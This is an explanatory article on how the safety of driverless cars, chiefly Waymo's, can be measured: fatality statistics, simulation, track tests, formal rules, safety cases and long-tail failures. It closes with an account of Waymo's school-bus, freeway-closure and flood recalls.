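With two fatal crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to more than double it. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes 43% of the time, so the number of deaths alone is weak evidence of whether Waymo is safer.

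If Waymo's count is zero because its cars apparently caused neither crash, the human benchmark must also leave out crashes that the driver didn't cause. If human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, the benchmark falls to about 0.55, and a fleet with a perfect record needs 550 million miles to show a lower rate.

Fault can also be hard to establish. In Denver in August, a driver rear-ended a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Westword reported that both drivers blamed the Waymo for stopping without reason, while the company said its car had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely. An oddly timed stop can contribute to a crash for which someone else is legally responsible, and a count of all crashes, regardless of fault, at least includes such cases.

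The figure of 1.09 is also only a rough benchmark for Waymo. It counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts crashed vehicles. At 1.5 vehicles per death, the human rate in Waymo's unit would be about 1.6, and human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance 18% of the time, which is better for Waymo but still inconclusive. However, the national figure includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about 23 per 100 million miles, and types of road where Waymo's cars do little or no driving. Kalra and Paddock warn that the benchmark also changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

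Waymo agrees that it can't yet test for a difference in deaths, but it has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes in advance and says it will make the comparison once it calculates that it could detect a difference. This is good practice, because a company that tested its record after every month without a fatal crash could eventually publish a favourable result that was due to luck.

### New software, old miles

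The RAND calculation also assumes that the chance of a death stays the same in every mile, which isn't true of a fleet that gets new software.

Counting only the miles driven by the current release would solve this problem but leave almost no data. If a release had covered 20 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. Waymo therefore pools almost all its driverless miles. It argues that most of those miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking.

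Pooling miles from different software versions is a reasonable way to estimate how much good Waymo's cars have done so far. It is weaker evidence about next month's software. Most releases are presumably improvements, in which case the old miles make the current cars look worse than they are. But retraining a network can improve its average driving and still make it worse in some rare situations, which may be where most deaths happen. Waymo has also had to change its software to correct known faults. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025 and another of nearly 3,900 in June 2026.

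### Inferring deaths from injuries

Waymo's injury record is already strong, so the obvious shortcut is to assume that deaths have fallen by a similar proportion. There is good reason to expect this because, as Waymo points out, its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, impairment and distraction. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes.

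A lower injury rate implies a lower death rate only if driverless cars have about as many deaths per injury as human drivers do, or fewer. They might have more, because a car could be excellent at avoiding everyday collisions but, once in several hundred million miles, fail to recognise something and hit it at full speed. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" partly guards against this by including deaths. If it counted only injured survivors, a system that killed people would look safer than one that injured them. But the category still can't show what share of these crashes will be fatal over a longer distance.

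### Simulation

Nearly all simulated miles are uneventful, as on the road. Testers therefore make dangerous moments more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once per million miles in real traffic, and the simulator makes this happen once per thousand miles. Cut-ins are then a thousand times more frequent than in real traffic, so each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. If the software meets ten cut-ins over 10,000 simulated miles and crashes in four of them, the estimate is 0.004 crashes in 10,000 miles, or 0.4 per million. Ordinary simulation would need many millions of miles for a usable estimate.

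In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. They first simulated ordinary traffic and checked that its drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan (2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00). Then they trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves at moments that would challenge the software under test.

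That software was Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The researchers also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. Autoware is a research platform, so the result can't be used to judge Waymo, but it shows that accelerated simulation can identify unsafe driving software without anyone getting hurt.

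A good result is harder to trust. The correction depends on how often each danger occurs in real traffic, and nobody can supply that number for a danger nobody has thought of. The simulated Michigan traffic matched the real rate of crashes of all kinds, but deaths are nearly 300 times rarer than those crashes, so a simulator could get the common crashes right and the fatal ones wrong. Its drivers also behave like people in recorded traffic, who may act differently around a driverless taxi. And a simulator that gives the software the exact positions of other road users doesn't test the recognition step, where the software can miss the child beside the van.

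### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also studied deaths directly by reconstructing fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with its own software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a drunk or speeding driver with software that doesn't drink or speed removes the cause of the crash before the simulation begins. The 82% is more informative because someone else creates the danger and the software has to respond to it. Even a perfect driver could not avoid all of these crashes if some were like the one in San Francisco, where the Waymo was stopped in a line of traffic.

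A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had. A driverless fleet's death rate is the human rate, minus the deaths it avoids, plus any deaths from mistakes that people wouldn't make. If the cars avoided 90% of the deaths that occur with human drivers, 0.11 per 100 million miles would remain. If they also caused new kinds of fatal crash at a rate of 0.5, the total would be 0.61, and the improvement would be 44% instead of 90%. Replaying old crashes can't reveal the rate of these new crashes. Driving may not reveal it soon either, because at a rate of 0.5 there is about a one in four chance that none would happen in 271.3 million miles.

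The reconstructions also depend on estimates of how fast everyone was going and when each person could have seen the danger, and Waymo was testing its own product.

### An attentive human as the yardstick

No crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, but testers can use simulation to compare an automated system with a model of such a driver. They run each through the same dangerous situation and see which avoids the crash. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", and uses it when deciding whether its software is good enough at avoiding collisions.

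This is a more demanding standard than the average human driver, but the result depends on the reaction time assumed in the model. In the first section's example, a car is travelling at 25 miles an hour when a child appears 20 metres ahead. With the same braking, a driver who reacts in 0.9 seconds stops after about 19 metres, while one who takes 1.1 seconds hits the child at about 9 miles an hour. Changing the assumed reaction time by a fifth of a second can therefore determine whether the software beats the human or only equals it. Real reaction times vary by more than that, depending on how surprising the event is, so the designers' choice of reaction time should be checked independently.

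The comparison with NIEON also begins after the danger has arisen, so it can show that a car reacts well in emergencies but not that it gets into few of them. Good drivers prevent much of the danger, for example by slowing down beside a parked van. Suppose a driverless car gets into ten dangerous situations per million miles and escapes 90% of them, while an attentive person gets into four and escapes 80%. The car is better at escaping, but it has 1 crash per million miles and the person has 0.8.

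### Track tests

Liu and colleagues also devised a test, similar to a driving exam, that covers 14 skills, such as turning left across oncoming traffic and responding to a pedestrian. They graded the difficulty of each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. In the hardest cases, the car could avoid a crash only by braking harder than 99% of those drivers had. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant the car failed that skill.

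In simulation, Autoware passed six of the 14 skill tests. It never hit anyone at a marked crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. On a physical track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving on only two skills, and it passed both. They describe this as a demonstration that the method works outside a simulator, so it doesn't establish how safe Tesla's software is.

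RAND's reasoning shows that passing a test can prove very little. Autoware's crosswalk test had 50 cases, each run three times, and none of the 150 runs ended in a collision. If the runs were independent, that rules out a failure rate above about 2% per encounter, at 95% confidence. The test cases were harder than most real encounters, but a city taxi fleet meets pedestrians at crosswalks many thousands of times a day, so even a far lower failure rate would be disastrous.

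Track tests are still useful because an outsider can run them without access to the company's code. They set a minimum standard, which Autoware didn't meet. But a company that knows the cases in advance can train for them. The 14 skills also represent only some types of crash, which made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the local county in 2021.

### Formal rules

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017 to replace some of the statistics with proof. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns common-sense duties into mathematical rules. A car must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, be careful where it can't see, not insist on its right of way, and avoid a crash caused by someone else if it can do so without causing another.

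The rule for following another car shows how this works. Suppose the car in front, travelling at speed *u*, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. The car behind is travelling at *v*. During its response time *t* it might still be accelerating, at most at *a*, and after that it brakes at no less than *b*. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs:

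*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

With both cars at 25 miles an hour, a response time of 0.3 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 9.5 metres. If the designers count on their own car braking at only *b* = 4 metres per second squared, the gap grows to 13 metres. As long as the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this gap can't run into the car in front, and no amount of driving could establish that as firmly.

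It is hard to choose what to assume about other road users. If designers assume the worst, the car will leave gaps so large that other drivers constantly fill them, but if they assume too little, the proof won't cover the emergencies that kill people. The rules also apply only to what the car has detected, so a formula for a safe distance can't protect a child whom the network has classified as part of a van.

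To address the detection problem, Mobileye builds two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. If each misses an object once in 10,000 times and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 100 million times, and testers only have to verify the two much higher individual rates. But if just 1% of one system's misses coincide with the other's, for example because of heavy rain or an object that was rare in both systems' training data, the joint rate is one in a million. Testers would need a great deal of data to discover this 100-fold increase.

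RSS can therefore remove one kind of mistake from the planning software if engineers implement the rules correctly. But it defines safety in terms of blame, and people can still die in crashes where the self-driving car did nothing wrong, as happened with the Waymo in the San Francisco queue.

### The safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so companies combine them in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and some researchers now want them for AI models.

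A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a car is acceptably safe without a driver on a certain city's streets. Its writers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles at least as well as an attentive human would. Each smaller claim needs evidence, which could come from simulations, track tests and the injury record. The writers must also state their assumptions, such as how often pedestrians step out in that city. A critic can then challenge a particular assumption or ask for a missing test, which is much harder with a general assurance that the car is safe.

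The main American standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, including how the company will keep checking its assumptions once the vehicles are in use. It doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum death rate. Liu and colleagues include UL 4600 among the standards they consider inadequate for Level 4 cars, which they say concentrate on equipment and malfunctions and rely on predetermined scenarios. That criticism seems fairer when applied to the crash-test programmes on their list, because a company following UL 4600 presents an argument for safety and could use Liu and colleagues' own test as part of its evidence.

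Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety case. The company divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and reviews both the claims and the evidence before it deploys the cars. Its tests cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service, and Waymo says it evaluates every new candidate configuration this way. In principle, it can then approve new software without waiting for hundreds of millions of new miles. If approved releases keep having few injury crashes, that is some reason to trust the next approval, though the crash record can't yet provide the same check for deaths.

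The main objection is that the company writes its own argument. It chooses which hazards to list, what counts as enough evidence and how much risk is "unreasonable", and it loses money every day its cars stay off the road. People trying to show that their product is safe tend to look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws that would defeat their argument. Uber is a warning against relying on a company's own judgment of risk. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, federal investigators cited an "inadequate safety culture" and inadequate procedures for assessing risk, according to NBC Bay Area.

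The company has to write at least the first draft of the safety case, because outsiders don't know the system well enough. The choice of reviewers matters more. Waymo says its safety case provides independent analysis of its release process, but independence is worth little unless the reviewers can see the unfavourable results and stop a release.

California's freeway ban supports the objection. CBS News reported that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The ban will remain until the company shows that its new corrections work. Waymo still has to supply the evidence, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles now decides whether it is good enough.

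## Why are rare situations hard for a learned driver?

A learned driver is least reliable in situations that were scarce or missing in its training data, and city traffic keeps producing them. A safety case doesn't remove the problem, because it can only address hazards that the company has listed. Koopman and Widen make a similar complaint about industry safety standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They say the standards emphasise specifically identified hazards and assume that a human is supervising.

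### How rare things add up

Suppose that a car's software handles 5,000 kinds of situation badly, and that a car meets each kind once in 20 million miles on average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once in 1,700 years. But a car would meet one of the 5,000 kinds every 4,000 miles, so the same driver would meet three a year. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would meet 200 a day.

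Rare driving situations are together called the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations from most to least common. The curve drops steeply, then stays low and nearly flat for so long that the rare situations add up to a share too big to ignore.

Difficult scenes are rare in Waymo's own logs. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.39 million miles of driving for scenes such as construction zones, furniture in the road and animals. Their software selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The cars may have handled most of these scenes well, so this isn't a failure rate. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that not every rare case is difficult; a bright purple car, for example, is rare but drives like any other.

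Many rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Ten features of a scene, such as the weather, the light and the road layout, with five possible values each, give nearly 10 million combinations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and let the person cross before driving on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples for the car to learn the difference between these two situations.

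Engineers use the term distribution shift when a system works in conditions that differ from those in its training data. If a company trains its cars on dry roads and wet roads, a flooded road is outside the data. A damp road falls between dry and wet, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as either. Whether a scene is an edge case therefore depends more on the training data than on how strange the scene looks to a person. High-visibility vests are common, for example, but they would be rare in the training data of a car whose training routes avoided roadworks.

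A car can also fail when its training data matches the roads it drives on, because even a fair sample can miss rare events. Koopman compares these events to lottery jackpots. A million Powerball tickets are a fair sample, but they probably don't include a grand prize winner.

### Estimating the risk nobody has seen

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers will have recorded about 1,000 surprises for each car. They will have seen each of the first car's 100 kinds about ten times and may have fixed them all, but they will have seen only about 1% of the second car's kinds.

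The overall surprise rate can't distinguish the two cars, but the Good-Turing estimate can. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a log contains *n* surprises, and *f*₁ of them are of a kind that appears only once, then the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about

*f*₁ / *n*

If we remove one surprise from the log, the remaining entries will include another of its kind unless that surprise was a one-off. The share of one-offs therefore estimates how often a log of almost the same size would lack the next kind of surprise the car meets. For Koopman's car with 100 kinds of surprise, the log would contain practically no one-offs, so the estimate is close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 entries would be one-offs, so the estimate is about 99%.

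The estimate is reliable when the observations are independent and future driving resembles past driving. Neither condition holds very well for a taxi fleet. One storm can add a hundred flooded streets to the log in an afternoon, so the log seems to cover floods well even though the cars have driven through only one storm. A log from Phoenix is also little help in predicting how often cars will face unfamiliar situations during their first winter in Denver.

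The result also depends on how finely someone sorts the log. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) notes that with only two categories, motorway driving and all other driving, a company can claim complete coverage almost at once. At the other extreme, if every scene counts as its own kind, every entry is a one-off, so the estimate is 100%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activities into 78 finer states, the share of activity with too few examples rose, although the data were the same.

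The estimate also doesn't identify the unseen situations. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that such results give only the total probability of everything unseen, not the probability of any single event. Pal and colleagues sensibly propose weighting each state by how much harm it could do, but someone has to choose a weight for a danger that nobody has imagined. The log also has to contain the surprises, and a strange scene may never enter it if the software mistakes the scene for an ordinary one and nothing happens.

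### How an unfamiliar scene defeats each step

An unfamiliar scene can cause a failure of recognition, prediction or planning while the other steps work as they should.

Recognition fails when the network relies on a cue that happened to work in training. Koopman's team found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain or construction zones.

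Prediction can fail even when the car has identified everyone correctly. Koopman mentions students who dash across a busy road from their bus just before university classes start. A network trained on ordinary pedestrians might recognize them all and still predict that they will wait for a gap in traffic.

A learned driver can plan badly even with perfect information about its surroundings. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a standard situation and the other a change that the models had not met in training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. Its score still fell by 69.5% when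 trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. Another model, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to continue at full speed.

In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest models all fell from near-perfect scores to zero. SimLingo, which uses a single camera, planned its route along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. TransFuser++ has lidar, whose pulses bounce off a printed wall just as they do off a plain one, but it didn't react to the wall either. An extra sensor doesn't help if the network hasn't learned to use its readings in that situation.

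### Why the confidence score may stay high

The software's confidence can stay high even when it gets a strange scene wrong, because a typical confidence score compares the available answers with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them is right. These errors would matter less if confidence always dropped when they occurred, since the car could then slow down or ask remote staff for help.

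Suppose a network can choose between "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "road sign". It gives each a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A common formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If a person in a yellow raincoat gets a raw score of 1 for pedestrian, 2 for vehicle and 6 for road sign, the confidence in "road sign" is

*e*⁶ / (*e*¹ + *e*² + *e*⁶) ≈ 98%

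The percentages have to add up to 100 even if the network has never encountered that kind of object. Training rewards the network for sensible percentages on familiar examples but does little to constrain the percentages it gives for very different ones.

Engineers have tried to measure a network's uncertainty separately. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) distinguishes noise in the sensor data from uncertainty about the model itself, which should rise in unfamiliar conditions. One method is to train several networks and treat differences between their outputs as a warning. This works when the networks respond differently to a strange scene, but networks that learned the same misleading cue from the same data will give the same wrong answer.

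Other software looks for inputs that differ from the training data. It might catch a flooded road, but it could easily miss the construction worker's stop sign, which looks normal in every detail. This is because, as Pal and colleagues explain, a situation can be a valid part of the distribution and still have too few examples in the training data.

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Bosch researchers Gansch and Adee doubt that built-in safeguards can do much about true unknowns. They compare the problem to predicting the orbits of two planets when there is a third that nobody knows about. More precise measurements of the two planets won't correct a model that leaves out the third. For such unknowns, they recommend observing the cars in use and updating them. They also suggest restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive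 themselves.

### Rules, modules and end-to-end networks

A hand-written rule can cover things its author never saw. "Stop if anything solid is in the way" applies to a hay bale as well as a truck. But somebody has to write the rule, and rules start to conflict as they multiply. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* argues that engineers can spend years adding special cases that human drivers handle intuitively.

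A modular system keeps recognition, prediction and planning separate, so if a car fails to stop for a hay bale, engineers can first check whether the system detected it. But the planner receives only what the earlier steps pass on. If the system has no suitable category for a mattress, the planner may receive a wrong label or no object at all.

A network that learns by copying human drivers has few examples of rare events to copy, and people react inconsistently in emergencies. The advantages of an end-to-end network are that it can keep more of the information in the scene and doesn't need people to label every intermediate concept.

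Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and found that their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. The table shows five of these models and, for comparison, a program that follows written rules.

| System | What it uses | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
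| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera and a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras and a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Written rules and exact positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The researchers had extended the rule-based program in the last row to cover the new situations, so its strong result shows that the routes were solvable, not that written rules cope with surprises. A modular design doesn't guarantee good driving either. Autoware, the modular system that Liu and colleagues tested, collided in 71% of the cases in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

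These are research models tested in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. A commercial fleet has far more data. But the tests show that a model can score high on familiar situations while relying heavily on memorisation.

The newest attempt to handle rare situations uses models that reason about a scene in language. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about floods, parades and escaped horses, so in principle it could work out how to respond to an event that no driving log contains. *nuReasoning* (2026) argues that training mostly on recorded paths and labelled objects limits how well a model can learn explicit reasoning, and offers a dataset of rare scenes with written reasoning attached.

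The results so far are modest. SimLingo lost more of its success rate on unfamiliar routes than any other model that drives from sensors. *BLUE* (2026) uses language differently and raised SimLingo's success rate on those routes from 55% to 59%, still slightly below that of TransFuser++, which has lidar but no language model. The car may also fail to act on a fluent description of the scene, or the description may include something that isn't real, as SimLingo's did with the printed vehicle.

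### Does fixing surprises one at a time work?

The obvious remedy is to collect each surprise, add it to the training data and release better software. Whether this works depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are and how rare each one is. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) compares the problem to completing a set of collectible cards, where the last few take far longer to find than the first. With the 5,000 kinds of situation in the earlier example, a fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting every kind at least once. Waymo has already driven further than that. With Koopman's 100,000 kinds, each met once in 100 billion miles, a fleet would need about 1.4 trillion miles for the same chance.

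Koopman argues that if engineers fix everything they find in a billion miles, the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise improves only from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. To halve the rate, the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles. That would take 20,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, 47 years, and the roads would have changed by then. Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails to correct a fault, as in Waymo's trouble with school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes this worse, because it is hard to tell which new examples will fix the problem.

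Fixing faults as they appear works for most other software because, unlike a car, that software doesn't need to be highly reliable, as a participant points out in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a discussion on an AI safety forum.

The industry's best reply is that surprises are related, so a network that learns to stop for a horse may also stop for a cow it has never seen. If each fix also taught the car to handle 49 related situations, with no overlap, Koopman's billion miles would remove half of the surprises instead of 1%. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reports that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond well to construction zones and odd pedestrian behaviour without specific programming, and says that practice in simulation can then target their remaining weaknesses. Companies can also train on dangers their own cars haven't met. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary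 single-camera videos of rare events, such as dashcam clips, into training material, and found that this made a driving model more robust, although it tested the model in simulation.

Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* analyses a simplified network and concludes that extra data helps less when the difficult cases are spread along a heavy tail. It conjectures that real, deeper networks do even worse. Mobileye has an interest in this conclusion because it has long promoted formal rules as a complement to learning. Koopman expects generated data to help but not to be enough.

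Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and he put a question mark beside the heavy tail on his slide. They show that fixing surprises one at a time can fail, but they don't show that it is failing. Whether it works depends on how well each fix generalises to other situations. *Fail2Drive* gives some reason for pessimism, since swapping one obstacle for another was enough to cause crashes, but its models had far less experience than a commercial fleet. A company could provide better evidence by publishing what share of its surprises have happened only once and how that share changes as the fleet grows.

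### The same mistake in every car

Cars that run identical software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, which engineers call correlated failure. With human drivers, one may misjudge a flooded street and the next may not.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1% chance of stalling on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten cars stall each day, and almost never more than 30. If the cars all fail for the same reason, no cars stall on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 stall on the other day. Both cases average ten stalls a day, but only the mass failure blocks ambulances across the city.

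In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during a widespread power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, disrupting traffic throughout the city. A few dozen cars with the same weakness might have had little effect on traffic.

Correlation also undermines a common argument for releasing cars before engineers have found every edge case. The argument is that each remaining case is rare enough that the company can learn from a near miss and fix the software before the same case hurts anyone. In the example with 5,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet of 4,000 cars would meet any given kind about once in 25 days, which might be enough time for a fix. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, warn that anyone making this argument has to consider "correlated activation of edge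 cases". A storm can put 500 cars in the same unfamiliar scene within an hour, before engineers have studied the first report.

Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet share software, so a correction that works can reach all of them within days, but a faulty update can spread just as fast.

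## What went wrong with school buses, roadworks and floods?

In September 2025 a software update introduced an error across Waymo's fleet. Cars that had stopped for a school bus began to drive on while children were still getting on or off. In 2026 Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes and flooded roads. The company issued a software recall for each problem. In a software recall, a manufacturer notifies the regulator of a safety defect and corrects it by changing the code, usually without taking cars off the road. None of the first fixes stopped the behaviour.

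### School buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. All 50 states require other vehicles to wait, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened a federal investigation on 17 October, describes the incident. NHTSA had learned of it from the news. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

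By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 school bus incidents involving Waymo cars, according to an email to Waymo from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). Atlanta's public schools knew of six such incidents.

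Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and drove it on to clear the road. An engineer who tested the feature and the new predictions separately could easily have missed the fault.

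Waymo's engineers noticed in October that the cars were passing more school buses, and found the cause. The company wrote a software fix outside its normal release schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its internal safety board decided to file a recall covering 3,067 cars. By the time NHTSA received the filing, on 10 December, every car already had the new software.

But the violations continued. Austin issued its 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after the correction reached the last car. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. It considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December the district lent the company seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations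 followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the total was 24.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a car stopped for a bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Some earlier violations may also have had other causes. Waymo's filing links 12 citations to the software fault, the last of them on 14 November, so it leaves out at least eight of Austin's first 20. Waymo may have been right that it had fixed the fault it found, but a recall removes one cause of a dangerous behaviour, and the behaviour can continue if it has others.

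On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Both statements may be true. Austin's tickets came about once a week in the autumn, but the total rose only from 24 in mid-January to 25 in early March. That is a large drop, and if no more have followed since March, chance can't explain it. Even if most incidents came after the fix, as NHTSA says, they could still have been much less frequent than before, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix and nearly a year has passed since.

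However, a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket, so a year without tickets wouldn't necessarily mean there were no violations. If NHTSA's total includes the 19 incidents in the district's November letter, and those happened before the fix was complete, then at least 20 more must have happened afterwards to make up a majority. Austin's tickets account for about six of those. The rest would have happened elsewhere or gone unpunished.

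### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past signs for planned freeway ramp closures in Phoenix and into roadworks six times. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and that he thought he was going to die. Waymo took its cars off the freeways again on 19 May.

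In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone and some had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The recall covered 3,871 cars and software going back to March 2022, which suggests that the fault had been there all along rather than being introduced by a recent update. The cars probably began to meet closures often only after Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways.

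Waymo's fix was broader than the one for school buses. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had strayed into one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

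Eleven more incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. In one, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped its freeway service in every state, for the second time that year.

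On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The second recall follows a collision that occurred after something briefly hid the officer from the car. Waymo had finished correcting that fault by 6 November but was still working on the first, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo attributes the new freeway incidents to "unusual circumstances", which doesn't explain why the June remedy failed to cover them.

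### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and classified it as possibly too deep to cross, but still drove in at a lower speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

This time Waymo had no new software to offer. On the same day, it changed its maps and added weather limits to keep the cars off fast roads likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 cars. NHTSA acknowledged the recall and reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a permanent remedy.

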